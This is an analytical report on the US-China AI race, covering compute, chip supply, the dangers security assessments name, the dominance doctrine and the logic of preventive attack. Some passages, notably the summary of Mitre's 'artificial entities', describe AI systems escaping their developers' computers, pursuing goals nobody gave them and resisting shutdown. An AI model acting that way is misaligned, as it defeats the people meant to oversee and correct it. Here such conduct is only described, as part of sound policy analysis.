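China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind, which do not always run at full output. Even if the new capacity averaged only a fifth of its maximum output, it would supply 108 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts. The capacity China added in one year could therefore power all of them twice over, although China needs most of that electricity for other purposes.

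Cheap power also makes up for some of the weaknesses of Chinese chips. Huawei connects large numbers of its chips into systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, which are powerful but use more electricity than comparable American systems. China can tolerate this because it has plenty of electricity. Power alone would not put China ahead, but if Chinese factories produced enough chips while American data centres were waiting for grid connections, it could allow China to add computing capacity faster than the United States.

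#### A technical breakthrough

A new method that needed much less compute would reduce the value of America's chips. China has the researchers to find one. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Chinese companies also work hard on efficiency. DeepSeek has developed a way to reduce the compute needed for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text to one another, and Z.ai has adopted DeepSeek's method.

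The lead might not last. If the Chinese developer published the method, as Chinese companies often do, American companies could apply it with five times as much compute. The lead would last only if the developer kept the method secret, or if the method depended on something China has more of, such as factory data. No one can usefully estimate the probability of such a discovery, but the possibility is a reason to doubt any forecast based on compute alone.

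#### Losing Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design. If a war or blockade stopped its production, the American advantage in new chips would shrink quickly. China would lose less, because the United States has long barred Huawei from using TSMC, and the November rule restricts other Chinese chip designers too.

American companies would still have the chips already in their data centres. Based on figures for the end of 2025, China would need about 8.7 million more H100-equivalents to match the five American cloud companies. If the chips that Huawei and Cambricon plan to make in 2026 average half the performance of an H100, they would add about 625,000 H100-equivalents, and catching up at that rate would take 14 years. If Chinese factories reached their goal of making five times as many wafers, and chip output grew in proportion,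 it would take less than three years.

This estimate leaves out the chips that American companies have bought since, and production at TSMC's Arizona plant and Samsung's factories, all of which would lengthen the time. It also assumes that China's own factories would keep running, which is doubtful in a war because they still depend on foreign equipment.

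## Which dangers security analysts name most often

Security analysts who write about AI and great-power rivalry warn of war more often than of anything else. In a sample of ten assessments from 2025 and 2026, seven name a war between great powers as a danger, and five name loss of control over AI systems. Five other dangers appear in four assessments each. These counts measure attention rather than likelihood, since analysts borrow from one another.

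### The ten assessments

Each assessment comes from a research institute, a government body or academic researchers, and covers AI's role in competition between great powers. A danger counts only if the summary or introduction treats it as a real possibility, because long reports mention almost every danger somewhere.

RAND, a research organisation in California, published six of the ten. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), which was testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes problems that AGI could create. Another, also from 2025, is a mathematical model of the race to AGI. The other four are papers by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage, James Fearon and Karl Mueller in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume that RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania.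 The entries below for these four papers are based on the editors' summaries. A fifth paper in the volume is about governance, so it does not count.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published two more, *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) and *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The only academic article is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026).

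The last is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects American security. The report is 705 pages long, and its entries below come from two news articles about its findings, Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* and UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*.

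The third column counts RAND, CNAS, Rendall and colleagues, and the Commission as one group each.

| Danger | Assessments (of 10) | Groups (of 4) | Named by |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between great powers, including preventive attack | 7 | 3 | Mitre, RAND model, Kreps, Brundage, Mueller, CNAS 2026, Rendall and colleagues |
| Loss of control over AI | 5 | 3 | Mitre, RAND model, CNAS 2025, CNAS 2026, Rendall and colleagues |
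| Severe cyberattacks | 4 | 3 | Mitre, Brundage, CNAS 2025, Commission |
| New weapons or a disarming strike | 4 | 3 | Mitre, CNAS 2025, CNAS 2026, Commission |
| One country gaining far more power, up to domination | 4 | 3 | Mitre, CNAS 2025, CNAS 2026, Rendall and colleagues |
| Economic or political upheaval, including mass propaganda and surveillance | 4 | 3 | Fearon, CNAS 2025, CNAS 2026, Commission |
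| Weapons of mass destruction in more hands | 4 | 1 | Mitre, RAND model, Brundage, Fearon |
| AI in nuclear decisions | 2 | 2 | CNAS 2025, Rendall and colleagues |
| War over Taiwan | 1 | 1 | Commission |

The seven assessments in the top row describe several ways a war could start. Mitre, Brundage and Mueller warn that a country might attack first because it fears what its rival is about to gain. Kreps worries about miscalculation in the years before AGI, when neither government knows what the other can do. CNAS expects the race to raise the risk of military conflict "in multiple ways".

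RAND strongly affects the totals because it supplied five of the seven warnings about war and all four about weapons of mass destruction spreading to more people. If we count how many groups name each danger instead, the first six tie. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could draw in the United States, and if the Taiwan row is therefore counted as war, war ranks first again, as the only danger that all four groups name.

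The totals also depend on the counting rule. Brundage, Fearon and Mueller all discuss a strike that would destroy a rival's nuclear forces, but none of them counts in that row, because Fearon thinks such a strike would not work and the other two are mainly concerned with what a government might do if it believed one was coming. Counting every mention would raise the row's total from four to seven. Counting all of Rendall and colleagues' article, instead of only its abstract and introduction, would put it in nearly every row.

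Other documents suggest that loss of control would stay near the top of a larger sample. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) added misuse, proliferation and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) to a game-theory model of the race, and found that these shared risks could give rivals a reason to cooperate. This paper is also from RAND, so including it would have tilted the sample further toward RAND. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from a Canadian think tank, lists loss of control alongside war between AI superpowers, global tyranny and attacks by rogue actors.

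### RAND's five problems

Mitre asked the senators what the US government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans. He then divided the consequences of AGI into five problems.

The term "wonder weapons" refers to inventions that would give a decisive advantage to whoever gets them first. One example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot retaliate in kind. Systemic shifts are slower. Widespread military use of AGI could change whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them, whether a few precise weapons beat masses of cheap ones, and whether commanders should centralise their decisions.

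Empowered nonexperts are people who could build dangerous weapons with guidance from an AI system. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks advances in related fields are making the practical work easier. Artificial entities are AI systems that act on their own in the world. Such a system might escape from its developer's computers, pursue goals nobody gave it and resist being switched off. Instability covers the conflicts that could break out during the race, as governments react to what they think their rivals have or will soon have.

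The first two problems favour different countries. A wonder weapon would favour the country that reaches AGI first, which would be the United States if current trends continue. But Mitre also points out that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it, which would favour China's strategy of wide deployment.

### CNAS's five mechanisms

In *Superpowers and AGI*, CNAS assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and asks how it would change the balance between the two countries. CNAS proposes five mechanisms: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the information people see worldwide, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects.

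Of these dangers, only loss of control is plainly bad for everyone; the others could benefit one country and threaten its rival. Faster economic growth in China, for example, would endanger the United States mainly because China could spend the added wealth on weapons and influence.

CNAS and Mitre both name new weapons and loss of control as dangers. CNAS gives more weight to the economy and politics, and it recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society. Mitre has a separate category for amateurs with dangerous weapons, which has no equivalent among the five mechanisms.

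CNAS is also more doubtful about how much power AGI would bring. A country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS accepts that this may sometimes be unworkable. This caution makes its list more useful than a plain list of dangers, because it ties each mechanism to a condition that might not be met.

In its less cautious 2025 report, CNAS argued that AI would transform warfare, state power, genetics and catastrophic risk, and that China was unlikely to cooperate on any of them. It therefore urged the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. In its 2026 report, CNAS still wanted to keep American technology out of Chinese AI, but it also recommended diplomatic channels with Beijing. Prospects for such talks had improved by then, after the two countries' leaders discussed AI in May 2026.

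### Which dangers depend on a gap

Only some of these dangers require one country to have better AI than the other. Domination does, and so does a disarming strike, since a country with equally good AI could probably use it to protect its forces. But a government might launch a preventive attack while the two countries' AI systems were equally good if it believed that its rival was about to pull ahead.

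That belief could be wrong. Mitre told the Senate that what governments think AGI can do may matter as much as what it can actually do, and Mueller makes a similar point. This makes uncertainty about unreleased models dangerous. If Chinese leaders wrongly thought an American company had a secret model a year ahead of anything public, they could have the same motive to attack as if the model existed.

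CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The dangers that depend most on a gap arise in the second and third phases. But CNAS warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe it. Governments might then disagree about which phase they were in.

Loss of control does not require a gap, and a small gap may make it more likely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Stafford and colleagues (2022) modeled technology races and found particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. They also found that spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. The 2025 CNAS report also calls near-equal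 capabilities hazardous, but the danger it describes is that the two countries would abandon ethical limits on how they use AI. A large lead could relieve the competitive pressure, but only if the leader used the extra time for safety.

The spread of dangerous weapons depends mostly on how capable AI is and who can use it. A terrorist needs a model good enough to help, regardless of which country built the best one. The gap still affects timing. If American models became able to help amateurs make biological weapons, and China trailed by six months, open-weight Chinese models might have the same ability six months later. Governments would have those six months to prepare, for example by improving their vaccine stocks.

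Cyberattacks fall into both categories. The first strike that Mitre imagines would need a large lead over the victim's defences, but ordinary attacks on power and water systems do not. The Commission accuses China of cyber operations against critical infrastructure in the United States, carried out while China trailed in AI.

A wide gap in AI capabilities could also increase the danger from automating nuclear decisions, though that danger could arise without a gap. Two equally capable countries might both automate parts of their nuclear command to save time in a crisis. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal especially to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch.

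Political and economic upheaval could happen in both countries regardless of any gap in their AI capabilities, because much of it would come from each country's own use of AI. The dispute over Taiwan is older than the AI race, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the race makes the dispute more dangerous because so many advanced chips come from the island.

### Whose fears the count reflects

Nine of the ten assessments come from American institutions and none from a Chinese one, so the count does not show which dangers Chinese analysts name most often. Their emphasis may well differ. An analyst in Beijing who feared domination would presumably have the United States in mind, because it is ahead. CNAS's advice that Washington rehearse "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI might also alarm such an analyst. To American readers this is contingency planning, but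 a Chinese government could take it as evidence that the United States was considering a preventive attack.

Most of the scholars in the sample are concerned with what AGI might do in the future, but the reported findings of the Commission, the only government body, concern what China is already doing. According to Gertz, they include "AI-enhanced influence campaigns" aimed at Americans and steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan in 2027. UA.News, relaying a CNBC report, adds that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI. Taiwan appears only once in the table partly because most of the assessments are organised around a technology, while the Commission's is about China. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 recommendations in the Commission's report and identified AI, chips and data security as the main themes.

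The Commission also warned in its 2025 report that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). In 2024 it had recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The sample does not include an intelligence agency, which might have ranked the dangers differently.

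A survey asking security specialists to rank these dangers would show their opinions better than a count of documents. The large survey that Rendall and colleagues cite instead questioned 2,778 AI experts in 2023. The experts estimated a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and 40 percent of them thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

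These answers are some evidence that loss of control deserves its high place in the table, because AI researchers know the technology better than most security analysts do. They are much weaker evidence about war, because expertise in training models does not help anyone predict whether a nuclear-armed government would attack a rival's data centres. The survey is also three years old, and many people now expect AGI sooner than its respondents did.

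## The case that a rival's lead is the main danger

Many people who worry about the capability gap fear above all that the wrong country will come out ahead. They expect the first country with superintelligence to gain enough power to dictate terms to every other country, and to keep that power permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. Its best-known advocates are Americans worried about China, but the same reasoning applies equally to Chinese fears of an American lead.

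### From a lead of months to permanent rule

The argument begins with the claim that automated AI research would turn a small lead into a large one. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, superintelligence would arrive about a year after AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of progress in military technology in less than ten years. They might develop huge swarms of autonomous drones, weapons of mass destruction a thousand times as powerful as today's, and hacking tools that cripple an enemy's forces.

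Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

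He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If a century of progress takes ten years, technology is advancing ten times as fast as usual, and a two-year lead is worth

2 × 10 = 20 years

of ordinary progress. Some experts share the assumption about speed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the participants saw at least an even chance of such a tenfold acceleration within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

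At that speed, America's current lead of four to eight months would equal only about three to seven years of normal progress. For eight months to equal 20 years, technology would have to advance 30 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even a few months could be enough if AI improved very suddenly, because the leader might have far-superhuman systems while its rival's were still roughly human-level. The Gulf War is also an imperfect guide because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent too, but sceptics dispute this.

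A country with a large enough military lead would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on all its rivals and stay dominant. It would use threats or force to shut down every other country's AI programme, so that none could ever catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

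*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race to superintelligence, but it also explains what a decisive advantage would require. First, AI would have to increase military power suddenly. If the increase were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or attack the leader's project before it was finished. Second, AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities can refuse that enemy's demands.

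The argument therefore has four steps: automated research widens the lead, the lead produces superior weapons, the weapons overcome every rival's defences, and the winner makes its rule permanent. If each step had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the probability of all four would be 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. A sceptic could point out that the outcome is unlikely even on these generous assumptions, but an advocate could answer that a 24 percent chance of permanent tyranny would justify almost any precaution.

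### Why permanent tyranny counts as existential

Dictatorships are terrible, but so far they have not been existential catastrophes, because they end. Soldiers mutiny, officials plot, crowds protest, or a foreign army invades. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could protect a dictator from nearly all of these threats. Robotic soldiers and police would obey every order, and AI systems could check each citizen for disloyalty with near-perfect lie detection. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes Claude, similarly argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to enforce their rule, and that powerful AI may remove that need. If the regime also had a decisive strategic advantage, no foreign army could remove it.

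Aschenbrenner also worries that if a regime imposed one ideology forever, it would preserve that ideology's mistakes. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies to be able to experiment and correct their errors. On this view, humanity would lose most of its prospects under such a regime, even if everyone were fed and housed.

Not everyone would rank tyranny alongside extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere and said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Compton's preference is easy to defend unless the slavery could never end. So the case for treating tyranny as existential depends mainly on the claim that it would be permanent, which has the least evidence. No state has ever had its police and army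 run by AI, and such a state might still break apart in a fight over who succeeds the dictator.

The ranking makes a practical difference, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will go ahead, because 10 is less than 20. But suppose that the whole 20 percent is Chinese dominance and that they consider it half as bad as extinction. Then the expected harm is the same either way:

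0.10 × 1 = 0.20 × 0.5.

The figures are invented, but American leaders who held these beliefs would have a reason to race only if they thought Chinese dominance was more than half as bad as extinction.

### What the American advocates want

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to lead by about two years, partly because he thinks a lead would give them time to work on safety. He considers China a serious competitor that could build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks, so he wants American laboratories to improve their security drastically. Once it is clear that the United States will win, he wants it to offer China a deal in which China accepts limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States will not interfere in its affairs.

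In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" the technology (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). The word "acquiring" suggests that a country either has AGI or lacks it, as with an atomic bomb. A month later, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea had not yet had much effect on policy, and that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead rather than a race to superintelligence. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

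Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the case in several essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Cold War when democracies had the upper hand. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning machines that have the ability of Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can work on their own (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He thought they might exist within one to two years and could be the most serious national security threat in a century, according to Fortune (2026).

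Amodei's main proposal is to keep advanced chips away from China. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within the next several years, before China can make frontier chips in quantity, and that he sees no reason to help China's AI industry during that time. He has compared selling Nvidia's chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Amodei's company, Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

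Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China. The paper describes two possible versions of the year 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived:

| | If the United States tightens its controls | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI | Rapid adoption drives growth in the United States | China puts slightly weaker models to use faster, including in its armed forces |
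| Foreign markets | Chinese companies sell mainly to a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |
| Cyber operations | Stronger defences make it harder for China to break in | China gains more access to critical infrastructure around the world |

The paper's introduction mentions the possibility that China overtakes the United States, but in its detailed bad scenario, Chinese models are still a few months behind, roughly as they are now. Anthropic also says that the competition has no point at which one side wins for good. Its position is therefore milder than Aschenbrenner's or the Commission's. It fears that an authoritarian government with nearly equal AI would spread repression and gain military and economic influence, even without a decisive strategic advantage.

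Anthropic wants the United States to have a lead about three times as long as the present one. To show that this is achievable, the paper cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. But a roughly fivefold advantage in compute has so far produced a lead of only four to eight months. The larger lead would probably also require ending distillation, Anthropic's other main proposal.

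Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. The newsletter ChinAI, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and of ignoring contrary evidence. One passage in Anthropic's paper fits that description. Anthropic suggests that Chinese officials who call export controls futile are trying to influence American policy, but it accepts Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages as proof that the controls work. Anthropic might be right, since the executives have less reason to exaggerate China's weakness in public, but its reasoning means that no statement from Beijing could count as evidence against its view.

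### The economic route

A country might also dominate through economic growth, without a sudden breakthrough in weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots can do most physical work, the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year and far outgrow its rivals within a decade. It could then win by quantity, with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 20 percent a year while the other grows by 4 percent. After ten years, the ratio between them is

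1.20¹⁰ ÷ 1.04¹⁰ = 6.19 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 4.2.

If both countries spend 3 percent of their income on their armed forces, the one with the larger economy now spends 4.2 times as much. The smaller one would have to spend about 12.5 percent of its income to match that.

The example assumes that the trailing country grows slowly for the whole decade. If its AI is only months behind, it should be able to start growing quickly soon after the leader does. The table shows how much larger the leading economy is after ten years, depending on when the other one reaches the same growth rate:

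| Leader's growth rate | Other country stays at 4% | It speeds up after two years | It speeds up after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 times as large | 1.33 times | 1.10 times |
| 50% | 39 times | 2.08 times | 1.28 times |

With an eight-month delay, the leader is only 10 percent larger at a growth rate of 20 percent, and 28 percent larger at 50 percent. An advantage of that size would be welcome, but it would not let one country rule the other. To reach the ratios in the second column, the leader would have to keep its rival from using comparable AI for the whole decade, for example by cutting off the rival's supply of chips.

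The trailing country might even grow faster if it put AI to use more quickly, as China does in Anthropic's bad scenario. The economic route is also slow and visible, so rivals would have years to copy the leader or form alliances against it. It could plausibly make one country much stronger than another, but it is doubtful that a lead of a few months would bring a decisive strategic advantage this way.

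### The same argument from Beijing

A Chinese strategist who accepted the dominance doctrine would have more cause for alarm than an American one, because the United States is ahead. American advocates have also stated their aims openly. Amodei's "eternal 1991" refers to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, an event a Communist government would not want repeated. Anthropic hopes that an "overwhelming" American advantage in AI will deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing in areas such as trade. Aschenbrenner offers China a promise of non-interference, but nobody could enforce that promise if the United States had a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman conclude that such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

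Chinese strategists worry about losing the ability to deter the United States. According to Katzke and Futerman, these strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", a balance between unequal powers that lasts as long as each remains vulnerable to the other's weapons. An American superintelligence that could stop a Chinese nuclear attack would end that balance.

Other Chinese commentators have talked about falling behind. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst described China as "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have said they expect to fall further behind because they lack compute.

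These people fear military vulnerability and technological backwardness, but none of them describes permanent American rule. A government can have both fears without believing in superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese leaders would probably try harder to build it first if they believed that the first country to do so would rule the world. They may not believe this, they may think superintelligence is far off, or they may be hiding their efforts.

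American advocates would say that domination by a democracy is less dangerous because voters and courts can restrain it. American voters could remove a president who abused this power over other countries, but people in China would have no vote in American elections. If most Americans were content with their country's domination, it could last as long as Chinese domination would.

The stronger reason to fear Chinese domination more than American domination is how the Chinese government treats people already under its control. Anthropic cites mass surveillance in Xinjiang, where the state uses facial recognition and biometric data to police ethnic minorities. Aschenbrenner adds the detention of a million Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong's freedoms, though he admits he does not know what the Communist Party would do with superintelligence. The government's record at home suggests that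 its rule over others would be harsh, but it is weak evidence of whether China would seek to rule the world.

### Power inside the winning country

Katzke and Futerman object that an American victory could destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. An AI system powerful enough to defeat every foreign army could also defeat any opposition at home. A few people at one company or in one part of the government would control it, and they could stage a coup far more easily than any general could today. A race makes a coup more likely because the developers would work quickly and in secret, leaving little room for public oversight.

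Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the tools democracies need against autocracies could "be turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries" (quoted in Futurism). He also warned of a "surprise seizure of power" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026. A fully automated drone army, for example, might carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

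His answer is to restrict what democracies may do with AI. He thinks they should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder. He worries about swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over many years, and AI advisers with exceptional strategic skill. He supports new laws to protect civil liberties, and he wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human commanders. Aschenbrenner puts his hope in the checks and balances of the American constitution.

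These restrictions would have to be in place before anyone had the power to ignore them, and Amodei's timetable makes that doubtful. He says Congress can take several years to act, and in the same period AI could go from a toy to a country of geniuses. He also runs one of the few companies whose leaders might end up with this power, although he has warned about the danger when he could have kept quiet.

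Katzke and Futerman show that a US victory is not enough to prevent permanent tyranny, but they do not show that a Chinese lead would be safe. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China, but they would prefer both countries to agree not to build superintelligence and to check each other's compliance. Aschenbrenner considers such an agreement unstable, because a country that cheated might gain a decisive lead within months.

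### What would have to be true

A decisive lead would have to be long enough for the leader to put its new weapons into service and use them before its rival had the same ones. If the rival's AI trails by L months, and the two countries need T₁ and T₂ months to turn a new AI capability into working weapons, the leader has those weapons to itself for

L + T₂ − T₁ months.

If both countries field new weapons equally quickly, an eight-month lead in AI gives the leader eight months alone with each one. But if the leader takes five years to field a weapon and its rival takes two, the rival has it 28 months earlier, despite starting eight months later. Anthropic, by contrast, expects governments to be able to field new AI capabilities in weeks.

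The leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage while it lasted. A democracy with eight months to shut down China's AI programme by force might well decide not to, and it would then lose its chance unless its lead was growing. Many American advocates say they would rather negotiate from a position of strength, but that would work only if the threat of force were credible.

The evidence so far does not support the strongest version of the argument. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, and automated research has not yet produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. For now, advocates can reasonably reply that they are talking about much more capable systems than today's. That reply will become less convincing if AI takes over most AI research and the gap still does not widen.

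The best early evidence for this view would be a gap that grew from months to years as laboratories automated their research. A new weapon that the trailing country could neither copy nor counter, even after its AI had caught up, would be stronger evidence. Evidence for the economic route would be one country's growth rising above 10 percent a year and staying there while its rival's did not. If AI systems had done most AI research for two years and the trailing country was still only six months behind, the claim that a small lead becomes a decisive one would probably be wrong.

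## The case that a wide gap invites a preventive attack

If one country were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, its rival might attack while it still could. Analysts who fear this worry most about the months or years before superintelligence exists, and mostly expect the trailing country to start the fighting. Katzke and Futerman think the danger follows from the dominance doctrine. If superintelligence would let the United States rule the world, China has good reason to stop the United States from building it, even at the risk of war.

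Karl Mueller of RAND, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, defines a preventive attack as one that weakens an adversary before a possible conflict or removes the threat altogether. He counts cyberattacks as well as armed force. In a preemptive attack, by contrast, the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. Preventive war is usually illegal, though preemptive war may be legal. An attack on a country's AI could target data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves, researchers or investors.

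### Why a bargain might fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments can normally both gain by agreeing to the outcome they expect from a war instead of fighting it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained one reason they may fail to agree. A country that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but it will have an incentive to break the promise once it is strong enough. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006 and showed that a rapid shift in power can cause a war even when each government knows exactly the other's strength and aims.

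Suppose two countries are competing for something worth 100 points. The trailing country has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance once its rival's AI has matured. A war costs each side 15 points. If the trailing country attacks now, it can expect

50 − 15 = 35 points.

If it waits, its rival could fight later and expect 90 − 15 = 75 points, so the rival will have no reason to settle for less. The most the rival will have reason to concede is

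100 − 75 = 25 points.

The trailing country therefore does better by attacking. Its rival could promise it 40 points, which would leave both of them better off than a war, but the trailing country knows that the promise will be worth breaking. If the war costs each side 30 points instead of 15, peace is better:

| | War costs each side 15 | War costs each side 30 |
|---|---|---|
| What the trailing country expects from fighting now | 35 | 20 |
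| What its rival could expect from fighting later | 75 | 60 |
| The most its rival will have reason to concede later | 25 | 40 |
| Better choice for the trailing country | War | Peace |

The trailing country gains by attacking when its chance of winning is going to fall by more than the combined damage of the war to both sides. In the example its chance falls by 40 points, so it gains by attacking if the war does 15 points of damage to each side (30 in total), but not if it does 30 points to each (60 in total). By this logic, a wide gap in AI is dangerous only if it changes the military balance a great deal.

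The example ignores concessions that the leader could make now. If the leader gave the trailing country something worth more than 10 points and could never take it back, the trailing country would do better to wait than to attack. The leader should be willing to do this, because it would keep almost 65 points instead of the 35 it could expect from a war now. A copy of its best model's weights might work, since the leader couldn't take them back, although it would be giving away part of its lead. Powell concludes that war becomes likely when power shifts so quickly that nothing the leader can give now makes up for what its rival will lose later. If power shifts slowly, the two countries can adjust the terms as they go.

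The example also assumes that the trailing country is certain it will decline. If it instead sees only some chance of decline, and expects the balance to stay even otherwise, its rival would have reason to concede up to 65 points if the balance stayed even and up to 25 if it did not. An attack then makes sense only if the chance of decline is above 75 percent. If the trailing country expects to get only 50 points if the balance stays even and 10 if it declines, the threshold drops to 37.5 percent. In both cases, its leaders would need considerable confidence in a forecast about AI.

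In a full war between nuclear powers, each side could lose far more than the 100 points at stake. If so, starting one would never be the better choice under the model. But a government might hope to cripple its rival's AI without starting a full war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that governments will carry out such preventive attacks, and propose to use the threat of them as a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Under their proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any country that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

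The proposal assumes that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower everyone else, as the conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. No rival would trust a promise not to do so. A country could develop superintelligence through what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A recursion might also produce a system that nobody can control, which would endanger the leader's allies as well as its enemies. Rivals would therefore want to stop the project whether they expected the leader to keep control of the system or lose it.

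*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the lagging state would also be able to carry out a preventive attack. Leading AI projects need data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Hendrycks and colleagues order the possible attacks from mildest to most severe. A government would begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It might then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil a training run so that the model performs badly. If that failed, it could use cyber weapons to openly attack a data centre's cooling systems or power supply. The next step would be to bomb the data centre, and after that to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues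 hope the milder steps would be enough.

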